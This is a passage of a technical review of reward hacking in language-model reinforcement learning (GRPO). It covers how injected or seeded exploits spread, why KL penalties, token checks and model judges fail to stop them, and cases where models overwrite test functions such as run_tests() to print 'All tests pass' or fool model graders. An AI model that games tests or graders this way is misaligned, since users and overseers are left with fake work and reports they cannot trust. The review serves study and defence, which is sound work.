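If injected samples make up 1/8 of the group and the model solves 40% of its own attempts, GRPO's push toward the exploit is 40% of what it would be if all those attempts failed. Restoring the full push would require raising the injected share to about 52%. Dr. GRPO keeps 60% of the push, and an injected share of 24% restores it. GRPO loses more because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and honest successes increase that standard deviation, so the exploit is amplified less.

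*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) derives the same GRPO curve for groups of 12 to 32 and describes the effect at a dose of one-fifth as relatively strong, based on the formula rather than a training run. It also models honest success by drawing the other answers' rewards from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and concludes that small doses remain strong even when those rewards average 0.4. This is probably too optimistic, because the graders in the paper's experiments give only 0 or 1. A dose of 1/8 keeps about 65% of its push with bell-curve rewards, but only the 40% described above with 0-or-1 rewards.

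### Contaminated answers in shared training

No one appears to have published measurements of how the effect changes with the share of reward hacks injected into a language model's GRPO groups. The LeetCode test used only one share, with four exploits alongside 28 of the model's own rollouts.

Blagoev and colleagues made the closest measurements, in a study of contamination in decentralized training, where several machines each train their own copy of a model and exchange written answers, so one machine's text ends up in the others' groups. A GRPO run on a single trusted cluster takes in no outside text unless a researcher deliberately injects it, as with exploits. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave GRPO out of their experiments on corrupted training data for a similar reason, because GRPO's rule-based grader needs no preference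 labels from outside. They mention the decentralized setting as the exception.

Blagoev and colleagues used four machines, one of which supplied contaminated answers. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. A coding version of the model had to solve math problems by writing Python. Each step had 32 prompts with 12 answers each, so 96 of the 384 answers, or 25%, came from the contaminating machine. The training code made one update per batch with no KL penalty.

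Each contaminated answer showed one of four behaviors: an irrelevant fixed phrase ("All hail to the thief"), the false equation 2 + 2 = 5, an unneeded code library import, or needless length.

None of these was a reward hack. The contaminated answers earned reward because they ended in the correct result, and the unwanted behavior was reinforced too because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A clean correct answer earned just as much, so the phrase itself added no reward. An exploit earns reward on problems where honest attempts fail, so the grader keeps reinforcing it once the model starts to write it. This suggests that a hack might need a smaller share of injected samples. But these experiments may also have made the behavior easier to inject, because the untrained models at first wrote mostly incoherent text in the wrong format. The contaminated answers therefore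 also demonstrated the task, and they had large advantages because almost everything else in the group failed.

Uptake was fast. In the quickest cases, more than 60% of the honest machines' answers to held-out problems contained the behavior within 20 iterations, and the share reached 100% within 50. The details differ by behavior:

- The phrase spread even though the model would almost never have written it. In the first 15 or so iterations, models often produced it with a word or two wrong. A variant that put a nonsense phrase at the start of every sentence also worked.
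- With the false sum, models sometimes wrote other errors, such as 2 + 2 = 3. The main count excluded these, so it understates the damage. Accuracy dropped significantly on held-out questions that called for the sum.
- With the library, models often imported it and then solved the problem without it, or called functions that it didn't contain. Neither counted as uptake. The honest models' rewards fell markedly during these runs, perhaps because calls to missing functions crash a program.

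On a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, uptake still passed 50% after 20 iterations, but most behaviors took longer to appear. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the delay to the larger model's better answers, as the formula for honest success would predict. The larger model mostly failed to pick up the library import, but it picked up needless length more strongly than the smaller model did.

### Spreading samples thinly or filling whole groups

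Injected samples made up 25% of each batch in these experiments, distributed in one of two ways. In the phrase and library experiments, the contaminating machine wrote three of the 12 answers to every prompt. In the false-sum and long-answer experiments, it wrote all 12 answers to eight of the 32 prompts.

Blagoev and colleagues then varied the share of contaminating machines. At very low shares, models did not learn the phrase, which was spread across all groups, but the false sum, which was concentrated in whole groups, lost little of its effect as the share fell. They conclude that training is easier to contaminate at low shares when the contaminating machine controls whole groups.

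Spreading injected exploits across all groups usually gives a stronger push than filling a few whole groups with them. If all honest answers fail, three injected answers in every group of 12 give a total push of 0.43, averaged over the batch. A machine that fills a quarter of the groups gives at most 0.5 in those groups, or 0.125 over the batch, and it reaches that maximum when half of its answers succeed. For the same number of slots, filling whole groups gives the stronger push only when more than 80% of the answers in the mixed groups earn the reward.

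*Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the usual loss divides by the number of all rollouts, including those with zero advantage, so groups without a signal shrink the update from the groups that have one. In its test on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, reducing the share of zero-advantage rollouts from about 40% to about 28% made the gradient 1.16 times as large. On hard problems, concentrating injected samples in a few full groups leaves many groups that contribute nothing, whereas spreading them thinly gives every group a signal.

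The two tests differed in more than placement, which may help explain why concentration held up so well in the experiment. The phrase was several improbable words long, while the false sum changed a single digit, to one the model already gave some probability. For the false sum, the contaminating machine also chose its own prompts, all problems in which 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 comes up. If 5% of ordinary problems involve such a calculation, a contaminating machine that supplies 25% of the prompts accounts for 87% of the problems where the behavior can occur, and one that supplies 10% accounts for 69%. The contaminated share of those problems may therefore have fallen much less than the share of contaminating machines.

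Injecting whole groups does have one advantage. The group contains none of the model's own answers, so the model's successes can't dilute the effect of the injected ones. But this matters less for an exploit like the overwritten `run_tests()`, which is useful mainly on problems the model can't solve. The exploit also fits every prompt in the LeetCode set, so choosing the prompts would not raise the effective dose. The thinly spread phrase is therefore the better guide to such an exploit, and very small doses of that phrase failed.

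Shared training with helpful answers provides a second set of measurements. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, trained eight small Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles. Each model trained on eight sets of answers per round, some its own and some from the other models, and treated all of them as its own text:

| Outside sets among eight | Total reward over training |
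|---|---|
| 0 | 562 |
| 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 1,093 |
| 6 | 946 |

The dose curve's formula applies to shares within a group, but the shares here are shares of the batch, because each outside set held a complete group of eight answers to one question. The peak at one half therefore has a different cause and does not confirm the curve. Amico and colleagues attribute the decline at six to weaker models' answers holding back the stronger models, and to the shared pool getting worse when every model draws more from it than it contributes. Some of the gain over the baseline may come from filtering rather than sharing, because the models discarded outside sets with zero advantage before sampling and the baseline had no such filter.

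In the same experiments, rewards oscillated more as the outside share grew, and strongly when it reached six of eight. The correct answer format also spread through the models so quickly that the experimenters dropped the separate reward for it. Models evidently need little exposure to pick up a surface feature that many rewarded answers share.

*OP-GRPO* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in flow-matching models, which are used mainly to generate images. With 5% off-policy samples, training converged 23.1% faster. With 25%, it converged faster still but was less stable and could diverge. The percentages don't carry over to language models, which calculate their updates differently, but the instability is a practical reason not to start at the 50% that maximizes the first push.

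### KL penalties and opposing rewards

Blagoev and colleagues repeated the phrase experiment with a KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model. Neither $\beta=0.01$ nor $\beta=0.1$ gave much protection against the injected samples, and the penalty harmed learning in runs without contamination.

There are two reasons to expect the same for exploits. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference, so the penalty has no gradient and can't oppose the first push. Later it does resist, but usually too weakly. If training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of whole answers, the best policy is

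$$\pi^{*}(o)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{R(o)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and an exploit that earns 1 more than the alternatives, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An exploit that starts at 0.09%, Qwen3-4B's initial rate in the LeetCode setting, would end at about 95%. The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but a penalty would need to be far stronger than these to keep a rewarded exploit from spreading.

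A reward that opposes the behavior is more effective at suppressing it, at least on the surface. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. Corrupting 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Later training on clean preference data brought that rate close to zero, but corrupted preference data could bring the behavior back, so the clean training had suppressed it without removing it. When the grader rewards an exploit, the reward doesn't suppress it even temporarily.

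### Token checks and judges

Blagoev and colleagues tested two filters on incoming answers. One uses the receiving model's token probabilities. If every machine trains the same model and samples only from the 50 most likely tokens at each position, an honest answer can't contain a token outside those 50. The other filter uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a judge, which checks each answer for errors and irrelevant material. Answers the judge rejects get zero reward.

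| Behavior | Placement | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Spread across all groups | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Unneeded library | Spread across all groups | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False sum | Whole groups | Did not stop it | Models learned it until about iteration 50, then unlearned it |
| Needless length | Whole groups | No effect | Did not stop it |

The token check missed the long answers because the model in training had written them. It missed most of the false sums because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". According to *Hail to the Thief*, Gensyn's blog post about the first version of the paper, the check caught roughly 20% of the false sums. If half of a group is contaminated and a filter removes a fifth of the contaminated answers, the total push falls by at most 2%, because the dose curve is nearly flat around its peak.

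An injected exploit could pass the check in the same way. At the line where the LeetCode exploit begins to redefine `run_tests()`, the decisive token might have a probability of about 0.001. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.96, no more than 40 others can reach 0.001, so the decisive token must be in the top 50. The check detects text that the model could not have sampled, so it can miss an exploit that the model would sample only rarely.

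The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. Blagoev and colleagues gave several judges 100 contaminated answers of each of two kinds, four times per answer, along with honest solutions from the GSM8K dataset. The table shows the share that each judge accepted:

| Judge | False sums | Fixed phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, with written reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
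| Qwen 14B, with written reasoning | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| Qwen 14B, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen 32B, with written reasoning | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The 14B judge was no better than the 7B one at catching the phrase, because it often failed to mention that the phrase was irrelevant. Requiring it to write out its criticism first made it far better at catching the phrase, but it then also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. Gensyn's post says the team had not managed to use the judge on programming tasks, but in the revised paper the judge blocks the library import completely.

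In the abstract of the 2026 version, Blagoev and colleagues say that the defenses prevent everything except the long answers. This overstates their success against the false sum, which the models learned for some 50 iterations even though the judge let through only 1.54% of such answers. The way GRPO calculates advantages may partly explain this. In a group of 12 answers with the false sum, at least one would get past the judge about 17% of the time. If one answer passes and the other 11 score zero, its advantage is +3.32. Averaged over many such groups, the total push would still be about 10% of the maximum, even with more than 98% of the contaminated answers rejected. The later unlearning also fits this explanation, because as the models produced more clean correct answers, rejected answers fell below the group average and the update pushed against them.

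Blagoev and colleagues also tried having each model in training evaluate the incoming answers itself, without a separate judge. At first the models were too incoherent to give a usable verdict. Training rewarded their solutions but never their verdicts, so they later drifted toward answering yes every time and accepted the false sum.

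## Can a very rare exploit take over once the model produces it itself?

Once the experimenter stops injecting exploits, the hack can spread only through the model's own samples. If the model writes the exploit in one answer out of a thousand at that point, hacking can dominate only if reward raises that rate. This depends on the model sampling the exploit and the grader rewarding it, so that the update makes the exploit more likely and the model samples it more often in later steps.

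### Why the loop starts slowly

Suppose the model hacks with a small probability $p$ and all its other answers fail. A group of $G$ answers then contains a hack with a probability of about $Gp$. In standard GRPO a lone hack has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ and counts as one answer in $G$, so the average push toward hacking is

$$Gp\cdot\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}=p\sqrt{G-1}$$

The push is proportional to how often the model already hacks. It acts on the log-odds of hacking, and a given change in log-odds moves a small probability by an amount proportional to that probability. In a simplified model that chooses only between hacking and an honest attempt, $p$ therefore enters twice:

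$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx c\,p^2,\qquad p(t)\approx\frac{p_0}{1-c\,p_0\,t}$$

Here $t$ counts training steps, $p_0$ is the hack's starting rate, and $c$ combines the learning rate with the effect of group size. The hack takes over at about $t=1/(c\,p_0)$. If it starts at 0.1%, it is still at only 0.2% halfway to takeover, so a run stopped then would show almost no hacking. It reaches 1% with a tenth of the time left.

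Luck matters a lot early on because, at a hack rate of 0.1%, a batch of 256 answers contains no hacks in 77% of steps.

If the optimizer rescales the updates so that every step moves the log-odds by about the same amount, growth is exponential. Halving the starting rate then adds a fixed number of steps to the time to takeover, instead of doubling that time as in the model above.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes changes of this kind with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it is associated with success. Their estimates closely tracked the traits they measured in GRPO-trained models. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics".

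### Exposure and the time to takeover

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this most directly in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with another language model as the only grader. Model graders sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of these patterns and asked which the model would exploit first.

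Their predictor is exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect per training step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per step, here 256. The propensity $\hat p$ is how often the starting model writes the pattern. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

The original model produced exploits far too rarely for the experiment, with only 19 of its 174,760 responses falling into any of the 14 families. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the exploits before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples (6, 24 or 80), and they rotated these doses across three starting models so that every pattern had a different dose in each. Together the exploits made up about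 a quarter of the fine-tuning data. A control model had the same fine-tuning without exploits.

They then ran GRPO for 300 steps and counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 runs with seeded models and in none of the three control runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two.

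Those runs were heavily seeded, so Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In each row below, the pattern named first won.

| Seeded patterns (share of fine-tuning examples) | Propensity | Judge's acceptance | Exposure | Predicted onset (step) | Observed onset (step) |
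|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of expert analysis (2.0%), claim of a proof (1.0%) | 2.13%, 0.59% | 61%, 90% | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 | 60 |
| Same pair, second run | 2.16%, 0.39% | 61%, 90% | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 | 50 |
| "{" (2.0%), "Thought process:" (1.0%) | 2.46%, 0.66% | 69%, 86% | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 | 40 |
| Same pair, second run | 2.58%, 0.56% | 69%, 86% | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 | 40 |
| Claim of a proof (1.8%), fake system notice (2.0%) | 1.40%, 1.87% | 90%, 30% | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 | 60 |
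| Same pair, second run | 1.59%, 2.02% | 90%, 30% | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 | 50 |

In the first row, the starting model claims expert analysis in 2.13% of responses, or about 5.5 times per step of 256 responses. The judge accepts 61% of these, which gives 3.3 rewards per step. The judge accepts the claim of a proof far more often, but the model writes it only 1.5 times per step and collects about 1.4 rewards, so an audit of the judge alone would have picked the wrong pattern.

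The predicted onsets come from a line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 earlier runs:

$$\ln(\text{onset step})=5.64-1.03\,\ln(\text{exposure})$$

This is about 280 steps divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, as the simplified model predicts. Before onset, exploited patterns had collected 234 to 804 rewarded responses, and the 12 winners had averaged 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate. In the simplified model, a hack averages 1.75 times its starting rate as it grows from 2% to 7%. The six lightly seeded runs reached onset earlier than the line predicts, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the expected step, but all six stayed inside the 90% prediction windows.

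The evidence that a larger seeding dose causes more exploitation is weaker. In the test's 24 runs, none of 112 pairings of a run with a pattern led to exploitation at 0.3%, two did at 1.2% and seven did at 4.0%. This gave p = 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The test had little chance of reaching significance because all nine cases came from the same four patterns. They scored 25 on the test's scale, and even the highest possible score, 26, would have given only p = 0.017. The near miss therefore reflects the size of the experiment more than the effect of the dose.

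Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In three of the six lightly seeded runs, the second pattern reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Once the first exploit fills most groups, its acceptance rate becomes the group's average reward, so any pattern that the judge accepts more often has a positive advantage. A model that adopts an injected exploit could likewise switch to another one later, if it still samples one that the grader accepts more reliably.

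### Difficult problems and honest competition

Lyu and colleagues ran the 24 core runs in pairs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. The original model solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. In seven of the 12 pairs the model exploited the judge on hard problems only, and in no pair on easy problems only. In fact no run on easy problems led to exploitation, even with exposures as high as 9.4. (The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty was not the only difference.)

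The group average explains much of this. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses, a pattern has an average advantage of about

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. For an exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the average advantage is +0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. On easy problems, the update therefore makes the exploit slightly less likely, because the judge accepts honest answers more often.

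An exploit that always works, like the overwritten `run_tests()` in the LeetCode setting, has a positive advantage in both cases (+1.94 and +0.75). By this calculation, easy problems should slow its growth without stopping it, though the delay could outlast a short run. Seeding raised propensities to only about 4%, so the pattern with an exposure of 9.4 must have had an acceptance rate near 90%, and it stayed flat for 300 steps.

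Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. The company, which offers training infrastructure, rewarded the small model Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for following visible writing instructions and also, secretly, for using the word "silver". It varied how hard the visible task was:

| Visible task | Visible reward | Steps until half the responses contained the word |
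|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| One easy check | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Here a very easy task sped up the takeover, whereas in the judge experiments easy problems prevented one. This is probably because the exploits earn their reward differently. The word "silver" adds reward to a response that also follows the instructions, so when every response passes the visible checks, only the word separates high rewards from low ones. A worthless answer to a math problem replaces a correct answer and earns the same reward, so it gains little when correct answers are common. The LeetCode exploit works like the worthless answer, since it earns the same 3.5 as a correct solution. In both settings,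 the exploit faces no competition from correct responses when the model can't do the task.

The order of problems matters for the same reason. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems, most of them with the `run_tests()` loophole. Hacking started earlier when training began with easy problems than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when the model has found the exploit and few honest solutions compete with it.

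### Seeding with about 1% of examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of accidental seeding. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and return one file with the solution and another with the test. It can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass, or by changing the numbers in the problem.

Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat under GRPO. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated unprompted.

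All the fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Within 100 steps, several started exploiting the loophole. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% during training for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In a final test where it always chose the most likely token, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of problems. Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

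Fine-tuning alone could have caused the change, so the most useful comparison is a run on Qwen2.5-7B in which Khalifa and colleagues removed the 190 or so cheating examples from the data first. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model ended up solving about 78% of problems honestly, so the cheating examples were responsible for the change.

In another test, the fine-tuning set always had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama 3.2-3B's cheating rate reached about 80% at all three shares, and it got there sooner when the share was larger. The 5% set contained 100 cheats, fewer than in the first experiment, where the model's cheating rate stayed below 20%. The share of cheats therefore seems to matter more than their number, though the two experiments also differed in the total amount of fine-tuning.

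Qwen2.5-3B behaved less predictably. It was one of the two models that cheated without fine-tuning, at a rate of about 60%. After fine-tuning on data with 5% cheats, its cheating rate leveled off at about 19%. The 1,900 honest solutions in that data may have taught it enough arithmetic to make cheating less worthwhile.

In these experiments the exploit started out rare. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, started from models that already hacked in a large share of responses, which shows how the loop ends. Their task replaces six digits according to a rule to give a 12-digit answer, but the grader checks only the last two digits. Every prompt contains a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint is a hack. They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on two mixtures of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each:

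| Fine-tuning mixture (correct / hacked / rejected) | Hacks before and after GRPO | Correct answers before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 49.2% → 98.3% | 31.2% → 0.5% |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 39.1% → 97.2% | 30.5% → 2.2% |

Hacks and correct answers earned exactly the same reward, and hacks still drove out correct answers within 320 responses. In a simplified model with one adjustable score for each kind of answer, the ratio of hacks $p_H$ to correct answers $p_G$ changes as

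$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G}\ \propto\ (p_H-p_G)(1-p_H-p_G)$$

Whichever rewarded behavior is more common increases its lead. Each mixture had equal numbers of correct answers and hacks, but both fine-tuned models hacked more often than they answered correctly, so this formula predicts the result in both rows.

The full analysis by Moya and colleagues is more complicated because different answers share a network's weights. Training on correct answers can therefore make hacks more likely too, and hacks that start as a minority can become more common. In a small simulation, correctness rose and then fell when hacks made up 30% of the accepted answers at the start, but rose for the whole recorded period when they made up 10%. Moya and colleagues warn that their two mixtures can't isolate the effect of the starting proportions, since fine-tuning on a different mixture also changes how the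 model responds to later updates.

### Is any exploit too rare to take over?

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no safe rarity threshold". Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in their main runs below an exposure of 1.92. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "strict threshold" in training with all-or-nothing rewards.

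Prime Intellect's claim rests on runs in which Llama 3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and a single hidden word earned the extra reward. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing an exact quotation from a film, which is no hack but poses the same problem of a rare behavior:

| Rewarded behavior | Starting rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" (Prime Intellect) | 0.16% | 47.7% after 100 steps |
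| "Copper" (Prime Intellect) | 0.31% | Half of responses after 45 steps |
| "Ocean" (Prime Intellect) | 0.47% | Half after 44 steps |
| "Midnight" (Prime Intellect) | 1.56% | Half after 18 steps |
| "Forgotten" (Prime Intellect) | 7.81% | Half after 11 steps |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B (Clay and colleagues) | 0.00% | 0.00% at the end |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B (Clay and colleagues) | 0.31% | 0.71% at the end |
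| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B (Clay and colleagues) | 0.48% | 10.0% at the end |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B (Clay and colleagues) | 3.52% | 99.9% at the end, after about 40 flat steps |

The starting rates for the rarest words are rough estimates. All of Prime Intellect's starting rates are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" probably appeared once in 640 samples, and "copper" twice. One occurrence in 640 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. The runs show that a word with a rate well below 1% can take over, but they can't establish a law for rates that low.

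Growth in the rate makes Clay and colleagues' results look less like a threshold. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation about 20 times as often at the end as at the start, and the simplified model predicts a long flat stretch like this before takeover. After fine-tuning raised Qwen2-1.5B's starting rate from 0.31% to 7.96%, the same training brought it to 92.5%, so the model was able to learn the behavior.

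Run length therefore explains much of the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues' fitted line puts onset at about 280 steps for an exposure of 1, so a 300-step run can show little at lower exposures. If a judge accepted every exploit that their original model wrote naturally, the exposure would be just under 0.03, and the line would put onset at roughly 11,000 steps. That is a long extrapolation, but it shows how an exploit that looks safe in a short run could still take over in a longer one.

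The number of steps also depends heavily on the training setup. "Tuesday" appeared about 0.2 times per step in Prime Intellect's batches of 128, and within 100 steps it was in nearly half of the responses. The same line would predict about 1,400 steps. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher, and it is easier to fit a single word into a story than to replace a solution with a fake answer.

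Group size also matters. At Qwen3-4B's natural hacking rate on LeetCode, going from groups of 16 to groups of 64 raises the chance that a group contains a hack from 1.4% to 5.6%. It also roughly doubles the average push per response, $p\sqrt{G-1}$. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem can make takeover happen earlier, but that a model with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer and that identical settings gave very different results. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that the exploit is too rare to take over.

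The kind of exploit also matters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when hacking began varied substantially between biases planted in a judge, and links the differences to how closely each bias was tied to the task.

Some thresholds can stop an exploit from taking over, but they don't depend on rarity alone. If the grader accepts an exploit less often than the model's average answer, the exploit has a negative advantage, and sampling it more only makes it decline faster. The sampling settings can also exclude an exploit entirely. Deng and colleagues let the model choose only among the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so it can't produce an exploit that needs a token outside that set, however long the run.

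### Seeded models and injected samples

Seeding and injection both push a model toward an exploit, but at different points. Seeding changes the model before reinforcement learning begins, and can also serve as a test design in its own right. The model then writes every response in the GRPO groups, so the exploit spreads only if the model samples it and the grader rewards it. Injection puts outside text into the groups, so the exploit earns reward and affects the update even if the model never writes it.

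The results on exposure, Countdown-Code and the two mixtures all come from seeded models. They apply to an injection run only once the injections stop. At that step the experimenter can sample the model without injected text, measure how often it hacks on its own and calculate an exposure. Nobody appears to have tested whether this exposure predicts takeover as well after injection as it does after seeding.

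During the injection phase, the number of rewarded exploits is a poor predictor of when hacking begins. The LeetCode test injected four exploits per step. If these counted like the model's own rewarded responses, supplying the 234 to 804 rewards that preceded onset in the judge experiments would take 59 to 201 steps. But an injected exploit contains tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. If the training code treats those tokens as the model's own, each injected exploit changes the weights more than a hack the model was already likely to generate.

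Injected exploits lower the advantage of the model's own hacks as well as its honest solutions. When the injections stop, any hack the model still samples therefore gets a larger advantage.

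## How do injected hacks differ from hacks a model finds itself?

A test with injected hacks is evidence about natural hacking only if injected and natural hacks are alike in the ways that matter to the test. Training records from several research groups show how natural hacks develop and how often they don't appear.

### The natural course in Qwen3-4B

Ariahw, Engels and Nanda designed the LeetCode environment in *Steering RL Training* so that hacking would emerge without encouragement. A correct solution always earns the full reward. Some earlier tests of cheating gave models incorrect unit tests, which is a weakness because a model that edits an incorrect test may only be confused about what the user wants.

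Qwen3-4B was trained for 200 steps of 16 problems each, with thinking mode turned off. In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. By then the model had written more than 20,000 answers. Deng and colleagues list 992 problems for the same loophole, so one pass through the problems takes 62 steps, and hacks overtook correct answers during the second pass.

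The final test's prompts used function names from a list of ten, such as `verify_answer`, to rule out that the model had only memorized the name `run_tests()`. The trained models hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

Those 14% are left over from an earlier stage of training, when overwriting spread through correct and incorrect answers together until the model tried it in nearly every answer. Overwriting adds no reward to a correct solution, so it probably spread because the same lines earned reward on problems the model couldn't solve. Late in some runs, the model went from correct answers with overwritten tests to plain hacks, so it was also unlearning honest solutions.

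Because of the mixed answers, the hack rate depends on the definition of a hack. *Steering RL Training* counts only answers that fail the true tests. Deng and colleagues also count a correct answer as a hack if its replacement tests are harmful, for example because they would accept a placeholder that returns 0. By that rule, the 79% could be as high as 93%. Deng and colleagues also define onset differently, as the point when half of all answers are hacks, so their onset steps are not directly comparable to the 80 to 100 steps above.

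One variation tested whether the model had simply misunderstood what `run_tests()` was for. The prompt explained that the function checks test cases and raises an error if any fails. The model still learned to hack, but it hacked only about 21% of the time, compared with 79% in the main setting. Some of the hacking in the main setting may have depended on a vague prompt, although this variation was run only once and results vary a lot between runs.

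Qwen3-4B also finds hacks on its own outside of code. A later workshop paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, adds a medical chat environment, where the model hacks through sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a biography-writing task.

### Attempt, retreat and return

Other models took a different route to the same exploit. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Both models could overwrite `run_tests()`, and no prompt told them to. The rewards, the group size of 16 and the 200 training steps matched those in the Qwen3-4B runs. Hacking went through three phases in both models, with five random seeds each:

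| Training steps | Typical behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Many answers replace the tests with new assertions | The model's own code fails them, so the reward stays low |
| About 10 to 25 | Honest attempts | Few succeed on medium and hard problems |
| From about 25 | Answers replace the tests with print statements | The tests always pass, and hacking dominates |

An answer by Phi-4-mini from step 5 shows why the early attempts failed. The task was to write a function that checks whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. The model wrote a real attempt at the function, followed by its own `run_tests()` with three assertions. The last assertion is wrong because it says "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart, when they differ by one inserted letter. This looks more like a programmer's habit of adding tests than an attempt to cheat, although Wu and Tang classify it as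 a failed hack. By step 100, the same model's `run_tests()` printed "All tests pass" without checking anything.

Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice in the middle phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, which made their later hacks better. A simpler explanation may be enough. The common form of overwriting, which uses assertions that the model's own code can't pass, rarely earns a reward, while the rare form, which uses print statements, always does. GRPO would therefore reduce the first form and increase the second, so the total would dip and then rise even if the models learned nothing from solving problems.

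The return to hacking depended on how often honest answers earned a reward. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, whereas Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, returned to hacking. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 of the 256 answers in a step. Lower limits shortened the honest phase in both models.

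By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. Without access to the tests, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for versions trained without the loophole. Wu and Tang also ran Qwen3-4B without their suppression method, Advantage Modification, as a baseline. It hacked 79.0% of the time, close to the rate in *Steering RL Training*.

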